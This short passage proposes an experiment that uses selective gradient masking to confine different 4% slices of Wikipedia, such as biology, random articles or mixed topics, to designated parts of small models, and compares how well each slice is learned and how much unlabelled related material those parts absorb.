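The performance lost by confining a topic to designated parts of a model may be more informative than whether the confinement succeeds. Researchers could use selective gradient masking to train several small models, each with a different 4% of Wikipedia confined to the designated parts: biology in one, a random selection of articles in another, and a mixture of unrelated topics in a third. If biology is a natural unit, the first model should learn it better within those parts than the third learns the mixture, and those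 parts should absorb unlabelled biology articles more completely. The random selection should show almost no absorption, because nothing would distinguish its unlabelled articles from the rest of Wikipedia.
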